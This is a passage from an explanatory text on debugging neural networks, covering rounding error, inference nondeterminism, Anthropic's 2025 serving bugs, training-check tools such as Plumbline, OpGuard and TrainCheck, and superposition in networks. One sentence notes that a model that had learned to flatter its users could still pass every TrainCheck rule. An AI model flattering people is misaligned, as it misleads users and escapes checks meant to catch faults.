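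One of Plumbline's checks tests whether training code has loaded every parameter of a released model, without anyone having to read billions of numbers. Plumbline fills every parameter with NaN before the code loads the model, then has a computer search for any NaNs that remain, which mark parameters the code failed to load. Plumbline then compares the loaded values with the original file. Activations have no such file to compare against. A coding agent chooses and runs the checks, while a person approves its plan and confirms each problem.

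## Rounding error and the lack of a correct value to compare with

A developer who has no file of correct activations can still compare a model's run with a second run on software that already works, as PyTorch's DebugMode does. The activations from the two runs usually differ almost everywhere, even when neither run has a fault, because computers round the results of arithmetic.

### Floating-point numbers

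A floating-point number has a sign, a fixed number of significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example using decimal numbers with three significant digits. The sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but it has to be rounded to 1,250, so 3.4 is lost.

Many neural networks use bfloat16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the digits. The first significant digit of a binary number is always 1, so the format need not store it and has eight significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers between 256 and 512, and only multiples of four between 512 and 1,024.

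So 256 + 1 has no exact answer in bfloat16. The true result, 257, lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties picks the neighbour whose last binary digit is zero, which is 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

A computer that gives either answer is working correctly.

Repeatedly adding 1 in bfloat16 would never move the total past 256, and a network's weights can get stuck in the same way during training. Bfloat16 numbers near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 0.000005 leaves a weight of 0.02 unchanged. In one training setup with a learning rate of 0.000005, Wen and colleagues found that 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values, while the loss looked normal.

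Developers accept such errors because bfloat16 covers about the same range as the older 32-bit format in half the memory. GPUs also usually keep the running total of a long sum in the 32-bit format, which has 24 significant binary digits, and round it at the end. More digits make the errors smaller, but the result still depends on the order of addition. Using Python's 64-bit format, Thinking Machines added eight numbers that cancel out exactly in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to zero.

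### Why the same prompt gets different replies

Language model software normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. An operator can remove this randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the replies still vary. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

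The forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation that depends on which GPU core finishes first. Thinking Machines tested the usual explanation for varying results, which was that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results to a shared total as they finish. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and every result was identical to the last bit. Willison (2025), in *11th September 2025*, writes that he, like many others, had believed the usual explanation.

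The order of addition depends instead on how many requests the server is handling. Servers such as vLLM combine several users' requests into one batch. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, some cores would be idle, so the software may split each sum among several cores and add up the parts. For example, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds up 4,096 products. One core might add them in sequence, while two cores would each add 2,048 and then combine their totals.

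Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 2,048 rows. The results differed by up to 1,669, in sums whose terms ran to about a million. Each calculation gives the same answer every time on the same machine. But users can't control which other requests a server batches with theirs, so the variation looks random to them.

A small rounding difference between two runs rarely changes the reply unless two tokens are almost equally probable. Rounding can then decide which one ranks first, and from that token on the two runs continue different texts. Their later activations are expected to differ, so comparing them no longer helps to find a fault.

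The effect is largest in reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared runs with different batch sizes, GPU types and GPU counts. Across 12 combinations of these, accuracy on a mathematics contest varied by up to 9% and reply length by up to 9,000 tokens, according to a summary in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

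The 2025 study also included FP16, another 16-bit format, which has three more bits than bfloat16 for the digits and three fewer for the exponent. For the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation of contest accuracy was 1.92% with bfloat16 and zero with FP16. The accuracy of a reasoning model of the same size varied by about 4 to 8% with bfloat16 and 5 to 7% with FP16, perhaps because its longer replies contain more near ties.

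Engineers can remove the variation by making the software split sums the same way for every batch size. Thinking Machines did this and got 1,000 identical replies, but the software ran more slowly. A forum post also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a task took 42 seconds, up from 26. The replies can still change on a different type of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* presents ReproFuse, a method that also produces the same bits on different types of GPU.

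### Three faults in Claude

When correct replies vary this much, a real fault is harder to notice. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs in the software that served its Claude models made their replies worse in August and early September 2025. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month.

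The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some short requests for Sonnet 4 to servers meant for texts of up to a million tokens. At first it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users got bad replies repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

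On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English reply might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining bug came from rounding. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, but the TPU compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. The numbers 0.439 and 0.440 are the same in bfloat16 but different in 32 bits, so two parts of a program can rank the same two tokens differently. As a result, the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

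In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. The fault was in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. The operation is allowed to make mistakes among the least probable tokens, but for certain batch sizes it returned completely wrong results.

A debugger would have helped little here, because the fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were enabled. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers reproduced the fault in a short piece of code that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. They then switched to an exact version of the operation and did more of the calculation in 32 bits.

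Anthropic normally benchmarks a change and releases it to a small group first. The benchmarks missed these bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and the scores were noisy. Privacy rules limited which conversations the engineers could read. The bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and planned to run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

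Much the same happened in spring 2026, when users complained about the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although the model's weights had not changed. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that the complaints came from three unrelated product changes, each affecting different users at different times.

### Close enough, or identical to the last bit

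Because correct runs differ slightly, developers usually accept any difference below a chosen tolerance. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *OpGuard* why this tolerance is hard to choose. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in a model's raw scores for the next token, but the same difference in the loss may indicate a serious bug. A high tolerance also hides small faults, such as a few missing rows in a gradient.

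Plumbline bases its tolerance on measured noise. It runs one training step in the software under test, and the same step in the model's original implementation on an ordinary processor with 32-bit numbers. For each group of parameters, it then compares the two gradients, g and g_ref:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The double bars stand for the norm. If the reference gradient is (3, 4) and the other is (3, 4.1), s is 0.1 / 5, or 0.02. Plumbline calculates the same ratio for two harmless differences, one between two runs of the same setup and the other between the reference in bfloat16 and in 32 bits. The check fails if s is more than four times the larger of these ratios. If the larger ratio is 0.004, for example, the limit is 0.016, and the gradient above would fail.

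In the results that Wen and colleagues examined, runs with no known defect reached at most 3.44 times the noise, and the defective steps that failed were at 4.35 times or more. The limit of four narrowly separates the two groups. TTrace, the tool by Jiang and colleagues, instead derives its tolerances from a mathematical bound on rounding error.

These comparisons can find faults even when the loss falls normally. In one case, splitting a model across eight GPUs made the gradient of certain weights eight times too large. But the comparisons need an independent reference. One of the five models that Wen and colleagues tested had no implementation in the library they normally used, so they could not use Plumbline to check its layers. And if the software under test shares code with the reference, any bug in that code will affect both runs.

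Zhou and colleagues argue that developers often don't need a tolerance when they compare training runs. Training uses a fixed dataset, so a developer can repeat the same work exactly, which is impossible on a public server. Their system, OpGuard, first fixes the random numbers, the order of the data and the software settings that change the order of addition. It then records a short fingerprint of the tensors at certain points, such as the output of an attention block, and finds the earliest point where the fingerprints from two runs differ.

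One of their cases comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. About 3,000 steps into a training run on a thousand GPUs, the gradient norm set off an alert. Expert developers spent five days repeating experiments without progress. The cause was a race, a fault in which the result depends on which of several threads acts first. It corrupted a few rows of a gradient on one GPU, only for rare patterns of tokens. When the faulty run first departed from a correct one, their losses differed by about 0.00001, far too little to notice on a loss curve.

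OpGuard has helped diagnose 20 bugs in ByteDance's training runs, reducing diagnosis time from days to minutes. It still needs a second run that implements the same mathematics, and developers have to control every harmless source of variation. Otherwise, the first mismatch between the runs may not be a fault.

Exact replay can also expose defective chips. Some GPUs occasionally return a wrong result without an error message, and only for particular data. ByteDance's SDCHunter looks for these GPUs by repeating the exact training work that went wrong, and has handled 40 such incidents, according to *SDCs in the Wild* (2026).

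### When there is no reference

Often there is no second run to compare with, because a developer who designs a new network is the first person to run it. The developer then has no test oracle for the network's activations. The loss can't serve as one, because nobody knows in advance how low it should go.

A faulty network also usually learns something. Gradient descent adjusts whatever parameters it can reach, so the working parts can partly make up for the broken ones. jbetker (2023) observes in *Techniques for debugging neural networks* that even a deeply flawed network often performs better than chance. When a new idea gives poor results, an engineer therefore has to work out whether the idea is bad or the code is wrong, which jbetker counts among the hardest questions in the job.

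Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 training errors that produced no error message. About a third came from the users' own code and another third from libraries such as PyTorch. Most of the rest were in mathematical operations, hardware or compilers.

The most expensive example is from 2022, when Hugging Face trained BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters, on 384 GPUs for three and a half months. The software split most layers among several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers for each token. Because of a bug, the training library scaled down overly large gradients on the first GPU only, so the copies, which should have stayed identical, gradually diverged.

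The loss looked normal, and the developers found the problem after ten days, while investigating something else. They needed nine more days to merge the copies and limit the damage. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a much smaller model. Merging its copies raised the loss on test text by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and 4.7% after 4,000.

### Checks before training

In 2019 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, published a recipe for training neural networks. Two of its checks need only a few examples and no reference run.

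One check is to look at the loss before training starts. A network with random parameters that sorts images into ten classes has not yet learned to tell them apart, so it should give each a probability of about 0.1 and have a loss of about −ln 0.1, or 2.30. For a language model that chooses among 128,000 tokens, the figure is 11.76. A much higher loss means that the network starts out giving high probabilities to wrong answers, perhaps because its initial weights are too large.

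The starting loss of a trained model is also informative, if somebody knows what it should be. Wen and colleagues describe software that swapped the rows and columns of 32 matrices when it loaded OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The matrices were square, so they still fitted. Further training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. Guessing evenly among 200,000 tokens would give a loss of only 12.2. But the loss then fell, and the run passed Plumbline's checks for stable training, which do not include the value of the loss. The agent operating Plumbline found the mistake by reading the code.

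A normal starting loss is weak evidence that a network is correct, because a network that ignored its input would also give every class a probability of 0.1. A high starting loss is not always a sign of a fault. *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) reports losses two to six times the expected value in some widely used image networks, because their standard initial weights make them overconfident.

Karpathy's other check is to train the network repeatedly on one small batch. Most networks can memorise a few examples, so the loss should fall almost to zero, and if it doesn't, something is probably broken. To find out how many faults this check catches, Gwardys planted 17 kinds of fault in 103 working networks. The table compares the one-batch check with torchtest2, Gwardys's library, which runs 18 checks on a single batch, typically in about a second.

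| Planted fault | Caught by fitting one batch | Caught by torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients become NaN | 98% | 96% |
| The learning rate is zero | 89% | 96% |
| Half of each input never reaches the network | 8% | 96% |
| The network never uses one of its layers | 0% | 96% |
| Examples in a batch mix with each other | 0% | 65% |
| Initial weights are ten times too large | 0% | 10% |
| All 17 kinds | 24% | 78% |

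Testing whether the network can fit one batch catches faults that stop it from learning. The test misses most other faults because a network can still memorise a few images despite, for example, an unused layer.

Many of torchtest2's checks use rules that should hold for almost any network, whatever its activations should be. For example, replacing one image in a batch should not change the predictions for the other images. Checking this rule exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image network in the popular library timm. Its raw scores for an image changed by up to 0.01 depending on the other images in the batch, compared with a ten-millionth or less for an ordinary network of a similar type.

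Even this rule needs a tolerance. In another network, LowFormer, rounding alone made the results for one image depend on the other images, and torchtest2 raised a false alarm. Gwardys added a second test to rule out rounding. After that change, torchtest2 gave only a warning, or nothing, for three planted faults that it had previously reported as failures.

Real bugs are harder to catch than planted ones. Gwardys reviewed 28 bugs that PyTorch users had posted on Stack Overflow. Nine were silent, and such a test could catch only three of those, all of which torchtest2 flagged. The other six were in the surrounding code, such as a program that shuffled the images and their labels separately.

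### DeepLocalize

DeepLocalize, the tool by Wardat and colleagues that found 34 of 40 faulty networks, monitors the network throughout training. For each batch, it calculates the mean of every layer's outputs before and after the function f is applied. During backpropagation, it also calculates the mean of each layer's weights and the mean of the changes to them.

DeepLocalize reports a fault if one of these means is NaN or infinite, has been exactly zero in a quarter of the iterations, or has stayed the same for 50 iterations. It also reports a fault if the loss or accuracy becomes invalid or stops improving. Because it checks the layers in order, it can identify the layer where it first found a problem and whether the problem arose in the forward pass or backpropagation.

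On the network with the unsuitable loss and the two missing functions, it stopped training after about two seconds and pointed to backpropagation in layer 2. That layer was missing its function f, and the loss was calculated just before that point, so the message directed the user to both mistakes.

DeepLocalize sometimes identified the wrong layer, because each training step affects the next and a fault in one layer soon affects neighbouring layers. In one network, the developer had set the learning rate to 0.1 instead of 0.001, but DeepLocalize reported an error in the output of layer 2.

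DeepLocalize also misses faults that leave the means looking normal. In one developer's network, the last layer replaced negative numbers with zero, although some of the correct answers were negative. The network trained without any numerical problem and predicted zero in all those cases. DeepLocalize also doesn't check for a shortage of training data or an unsuitable number of layers.

All 40 networks were faulty, so these results don't show how often the tool would flag a correct one. Gwardys built a monitor modelled on two similar tools, with his own thresholds, and it flagged 24 of 103 healthy networks.

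### TrainCheck

In the BLOOM run, a computer could have compared the copies of the normalisation layers after every step if someone had thought to write a rule for this. In *Training with Confidence*, Jiang and colleagues present TrainCheck, a tool that derives such rules, which they call training invariants, from programs that already work.

TrainCheck first runs good examples, such as PyTorch's official tutorials. It records which functions they call, in what order, and how the parameters change. Instead of saving whole tensors, it saves a hash of each, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the tensor does. It then looks for rules that match one of several templates. For example:

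- Two variables always have the same value.
- One event always happens during another. The function that applies an update, for instance, must change the parameters.
- Certain functions always run in a certain order.

Many candidate rules hold only under some conditions, which TrainCheck tries to identify. One candidate was that a parameter has the same value on every GPU. In the example runs, this rule failed 38 times as often as it held, because the software had split most layers among the GPUs.

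TrainCheck listed three conditions that the successful comparisons shared: they involved two different GPUs, a label marked the parameter as not split, and the values were in GPU memory. The last condition was also true of all the failures, so TrainCheck dropped it and kept the other two. The resulting rule, which the BLOOM run broke, is that parameters with this label must match across GPUs. When TrainCheck finds no conditions that separate successes from failures, it discards the candidate rule.

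Rounding is not a problem here, because the copies should receive exactly the same updates and so match bit for bit. When Jiang and colleagues reproduced the BLOOM bug, it first took effect in the second training step, and TrainCheck reported it in the third.

They also tested TrainCheck on 19 other real errors. Counting the BLOOM error, it detected 18 of the 20, each within one step of the error taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient norm found two, and in both the network had stopped learning entirely. TrainCheck's reports identified the exact cause in 10 cases and came close in the other eight. The two errors it missed were a run that ended early because the program had miscalculated the number of steps, and a bug that damaged the saved copy of a model. Both faults were in ordinary variables, which TrainCheck does not track.

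TrainCheck's false alarm rate on programs without known bugs stayed below 2% when it had five or six similar examples to work from. But six programs can yield about 3,000 rules, so even a low rate can leave a developer with many false alarms to read. For one real bug, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, 48 of them irrelevant. Some of the irrelevant rules required the program to call a function that its network did not use. Jiang and colleagues cut the 3,000 rules to about 100 of the most useful, and checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2%.

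TrainCheck can only find rules for behaviour that occurs in its examples. One of the errors involved a mixture-of-experts network, in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks. Only one of the 15 available tutorials for the training library trained such a network, so a random selection of tutorials would usually have missed the relevant rule. TrainCheck also can't analyse code that `torch.compile` has optimised. Because it stores hashes, it can detect that two tensors differ but not that a number is too large, so it is little help with an unsuitable learning rate.

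A model that had learned to flatter its users could satisfy all of TrainCheck's rules. Its copies would match across GPUs, and every update would have changed the parameters as it should. A developer would have to know what one of the model's activations represents before calling it wrong.

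## Why one number inside a network has no fixed meaning

In `remove_html_markup`, a programmer can tell from the name `quote` what the variable represents. A program compiled to machine code usually has no variable names, so reverse engineers, who work out what such programs do, have to discover what each variable is for.

Chris Olah's essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares reverse engineering a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations correspond to the contents of memory. An engineer learns little from an instruction such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y represent. Likewise, a researcher learns little from a weight of 0.3 between two neurons without knowing what both neurons represent.

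A reverse engineer also has to decide where in memory one variable ends and the next begins. This is often easy, because processors work on whole bytes, so most programs keep one thing in each byte. Olah argues that the function f, which each neuron applies to its own total, similarly makes training more likely to use separate neurons for separate things. But many neurons do not fit this pattern.

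The fourth assumption behind breakpoint debugging is that each value has a known meaning. Several facts about networks are evidence against this, but they don't all prove the same thing.

### Two neurons that compute an absolute value

A very small network can compute the absolute value of x, which is 3 for both 3 and −3. It needs two neurons with ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

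output = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Neuron 1 has an input weight of 1, neuron 2 has an input weight of −1, and both have an output weight of 1. The table shows this network and two altered versions. In one, the neurons and their weights have swapped places. In the other, neuron 2's input weight is multiplied by ten and its output weight is divided by ten.

| Version | Input weights | Output weights | Activations when x = −3 | Output |
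|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Neurons swapped | −1, 1 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| Neuron 2 rescaled | 1, −10 | 1, 0.1 | 0, 30 | 3 |

All three versions give the same output for every x, yet the activation of neuron 2 is 3, 0 or 30. A developer who reads 30 can't tell whether that is large without looking at the output weight.

Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry, because it alters the parameters without changing the function the network computes. Swapping works in any layer whose neurons all apply the same function. The number of ways to order the 14,336 neurons in one MLP block of Llama-3.1-8B has more than 53,000 digits. Rescaling works only with certain functions, such as ReLU, where multiplying a neuron's input by 10, or by any other positive factor, multiplies its output by the same factor. With tanh, an S-shaped function common in older networks,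 a developer can flip the signs of a neuron's input and output weights but can't rescale them, as Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) explain in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) proved in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* that, within a broad class of mathematically well-behaved rules for changing parameters, only reordering and rescaling preserve the function of every ReLU network. Particular networks can still allow other changes that preserve their function. For example, a neuron with an input weight of zero outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1.

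The result also shows how much of a network is arbitrary. The small network has four weights, but its function depends on only two numbers, how steeply the output rises to the right of zero and how steeply it rises to the left. Rescaling makes the other two redundant, one for each neuron. Deng and colleagues show that rescaling also makes only one number per neuron redundant in larger ReLU networks, where each neuron may have thousands of weights.

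So a parameter's raw value and a neuron's position in its layer are both partly arbitrary, but a developer may still be able to work out what the neuron does. In every row of the table, one neuron is active exactly when x is negative, and a developer could find it by trying a few inputs. Similarly, in an ordinary program, a programmer can rename a variable or store a price in cents instead of dollars, and the variable still holds the price.

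### The residual stream has no built-in axes

The numbers in a transformer's residual stream are more arbitrary than the activations of ReLU neurons. Layers read the stream by multiplying its numbers by weights and adding the results. Suppose the stream held only two numbers, 3 and 4, and a neuron read them with weights of 1 and 2. The neuron would receive 3 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 11.

Two numbers can also represent an arrow, 3 units across and 4 up. Rotating the arrow to point straight across makes it (5, 0). The same rotation changes the reading weights to (2.2, 0.4), so the neuron still receives 5 × 2.2 + 0 × 0.4 = 11. If an engineer rotates the weights of every layer that reads from or adds to the stream in the same way, the network's output stays the same for every input, even though the second coordinate has changed from 4 to 0.

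A programmer who paused the second version might conclude that nothing was stored there, even though the first version stores the same information with a 4 in that place. Researchers say the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing in the architecture makes the axes used to store the numbers more important than any others. The arrow's length and its angle to other arrows are the same in both versions, so a researcher can still look for meaning in directions.

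The numbers inside attention can also change without affecting its output. Attention computes a score for how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a list of numbers called a query by another called a key. Zhao and colleagues point out that in the standard design, an engineer can transform the queries with any invertible matrix and undo the change in the keys without changing the scores. For example, the engineer can double every query and halve every key. The activations that TransformerLens labels `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` are queries, so a single number among them has no fixed meaning either.

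Before a layer uses the stream, a normalisation step rescales it. In Llama models, this step is RMSNorm, which divides the numbers by a measure of the arrow's length. Turning the arrow does not change its length. For example, (3, 4) and (5, 0) are both 5 units long. But RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Because each gain is tied to a particular axis, turning the arrow can change the result. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, first merges the gains into the neighbouring weights. It can then rotate the stream without changing the output.

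With the gains left in place, only simpler changes preserve the network's function exactly. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that an engineer can still reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them. Coordinate 17 in one saved model can therefore be the negative of coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. When Sweeney randomly reordered coordinates and flipped signs in Llama-3.1-8B, its raw scores for the next token changed by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error. Flipping signs in GPT-2 changed the scores by more than 100, because GPT-2's normalisation step first subtracts the average of the coordinates.

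These changes matter to anyone who records a finding as a list of coordinates. In one test, Sweeney used an adapter, a small set of weight changes that improves a model at one task, in this case judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. With the adapter, the model was right 94.5% of the time. After Sweeney reordered the model's coordinates, flipped signs and changed the adapter to match, accuracy was 94.4%. When the adapter matched the new order but not the flipped signs, accuracy was 52.3%, no better than without the adapter.

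This problem rarely affects developers who fine-tune a model, because fine-tuning tends to leave the coordinates where they were. Sweeney found that 96% to 100% of coordinates still matched in several families of models trained further from the same starting point. A note about coordinate 17 in one model will therefore usually hold for models fine-tuned from it, but there is no reason for it to hold for a model trained from scratch.

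### Coordinates that became special anyway

The extreme activations in LLaMA2-7B are concentrated in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the stream. This suggests that the stream's axes are not truly arbitrary in a trained model, because if they were, a large value would normally be spread over many coordinates.

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates per token, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so its performance did not depend on those particular axes. The researchers also trained new models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. These models learned just as well, and the extreme coordinates disappeared from the stream.

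They suspected, but did not prove, that the cause was Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and so treats the stored axes differently from all others. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains why the suspicion is reasonable. If a developer rotates a network's parameters, trains it and rotates them back, plain gradient descent produces the same model as it would without the rotation, but Adam produces a different one. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that avoids the extreme values, partly by replacing Adam with another optimizer, Muon.

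Researchers can identify what some of these coordinates do. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) linked extreme coordinates in the last layer of many models to a tendency to predict common words. The other coordinates counterbalance them when a common word would not fit. The architecture gives no coordinate a meaning in advance, but training may give one a role, which researchers have to discover by experiment.

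### Why neurons are different

ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so an engineer can't rotate a layer of neurons the way one can rotate the stream. If two neurons have totals of 3 and −4, ReLU turns them into 3 and 0. The rotation that took (3, 4) to (5, 0) takes (3, −4) to (−1.4, −4.8), and ReLU turns both of those numbers into 0, so no later layer could recover the 3.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), Godfrey, Brown and colleagues proved that the symmetries of a ReLU layer map each neuron's axis onto a neuron's axis, without mixing neurons. They then tested whether this makes neurons easier to interpret. They gradually rotated the activations of image networks away from the neuron axes and counted how many units matched a known visual concept. The count fell in ResNet-50, a standard network. In two networks with no activation function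 where the rotation was applied, the count did not fall, and in one of them it rose. Both of these networks had far fewer matching units than ResNet-50 before the rotation.

This is good evidence, at least for image networks, that individual neurons are worth examining, though it does not mean that every training run produces the same neurons in a different order. Godfrey and colleagues also joined the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another, which had started from different random numbers. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling at the join, the combined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried, and it lost almost nothing when they allowed any mixture of neurons. So the networks had learned much the same information but divided it among their neurons somewhat differently.

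### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is easiest to interpret if it responds to one feature, a property of the input such as "this text is French". Researchers have not agreed on a precise definition of a feature. If any function of the input counts, then "contains a car or a cat" is a feature, and a neuron that responds to both cars and cats responds to just one feature. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that make up a network's activations, though he admits this is vague. He also suggests they might be the things that would ideally each get their own neuron in a network with enough neurons.

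A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated features. A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than a set of activations has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the idea its standard form.

Polysemantic neurons can occur without superposition. Suppose a network tracks two features with strengths A and B, where A is always larger. One neuron outputs A + B and the other outputs A − B. Both neurons are polysemantic, but the network has as many neurons as features, so the features don't have to overlap. If the outputs are 3 and 1, half their sum gives A = 2 and half their difference gives B = 1. A researcher who found the right rotation could read both features perfectly.

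Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. The residual stream has no neurons, but it can hold more features than it has coordinates. When it does, no rotation of the coordinates can give every feature its own axis.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest interesting case has three features and two numbers to store them in. Let A be "the text is French", B "the text is about cooking" and C "the text contains computer code". To keep them as far apart as possible, the network gives them directions 120 degrees apart:

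A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The stored activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. A programmer who reads only the first coordinate and finds −0.5 can't tell whether the text is about cooking, contains code, or both, each at half strength. A watchpoint on that coordinate would halt in all three cases.

The network itself can use both coordinates. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each stored number by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adds the two products and applies ReLU. For a French text, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. ReLU sets the negative sums to 0, so the layer gets the correct readout of 1 for A and 0 for the others.

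| Features present | Stored numbers | Readout for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

When the text is a French recipe, the readout gives half the correct strength for both features. When all three features are present, their directions cancel, and the network stores the same numbers as it would for a text with none of them.

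Whether this helps the network depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose the three features occur independently. If each is present in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with any of the features have more than one, so the network gains a third feature and only rarely makes an error. If each is present in half of all texts, that figure rises to 57%, and the network would do better to store two features properly and ignore the third.

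### Small networks with known features

In a real model nobody has a list of the features, so it is hard to prove that they overlap. Elhage and colleagues avoided this by training very small networks on invented data, in which they had chosen the features themselves. Each feature was a number that was usually zero and otherwise fell at random between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze n features into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then restore them:

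h = Wx, then x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h the compressed version and x′ the reconstruction. Each column of W is one feature's direction, and multiplying h by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, reads the features back as in the example above. A slightly negative bias b helps remove small amounts of interference. The loss was the squared difference between x and x′, weighted so that some features counted more than others.

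In one experiment, 20 features had to fit into five dimensions. A network without a ReLU always kept the five most important features and dropped the rest, as did a network with a ReLU when features were present most of the time. As features became rarer, the network with the ReLU kept more than five and let their directions overlap, starting with the less important ones. This overlap, called superposition, occurred only when features were rare and the network had a ReLU to remove the interference.

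A network with one dimension for two features can ignore either feature or store both, as 1 and −1. When the researchers gradually varied how rare and how important the features were, the trained networks switched abruptly from one of these solutions to another.

Larger networks arranged their features in regular shapes. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, many features formed opposite pairs, and others formed triangles, pentagons or tetrahedra. The researchers measured how much of a dimension each feature had to itself. For A in the triangle above, this is 1 / (1² + 0.5² + 0.5²), or two thirds, since B and C each overlap with A by half. The researchers warn that these regular shapes may be specific to their small networks. When features often occurred together, the networks tended to put them at right angles, which would avoid mistakes such as the one with the French recipe.

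None of these networks had neurons in the middle layer, because nothing fixed the axes of h. When the researchers added a ReLU there, features lined up with neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one feature. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, meaning they represented several features, and some networks contained both kinds of neuron.

*Toy Models of Superposition* also tested whether a network can calculate with overlapping features as well as store them. The network again had to compute absolute values, this time for 100 features with 40 neurons. At two neurons per feature, as in the small network at the start, 40 neurons are enough for only 20 features. When the features were rare enough, the trained network computed approximate absolute values for more features than it had neurons.

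Many of its neurons had one feature with a large weight and others with smaller weights. Their strongest activations would nearly all come from the main feature, while weaker activations could come from any of the features. Elhage and colleagues note that real language models contain neurons like this, which seem to have a clear meaning until someone examines the weaker activations. A researcher who labels a neuron from its ten strongest activations could therefore choose a label that is wrong for most of the inputs that activate it.

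The experiments prove that training can produce superposition and show when it does so in networks of this kind, but they are weaker evidence about large language models. One reason to expect superposition in large language models is that they contain information about many things that rarely come up. The researchers give themselves as an example, since a model may contain information about several of them although their names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens. But the researchers also write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and how far superposition explains the neurons of real models was still disputed in 2026.

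If it does explain them, a developer who wants to read one feature needs to know its direction, which a single activation doesn't provide. In the toy networks the directions are the columns of W, but in a real model researchers have to estimate them from activations, for example with sparse autoencoders.

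## The dispute over whether individual neurons can be read

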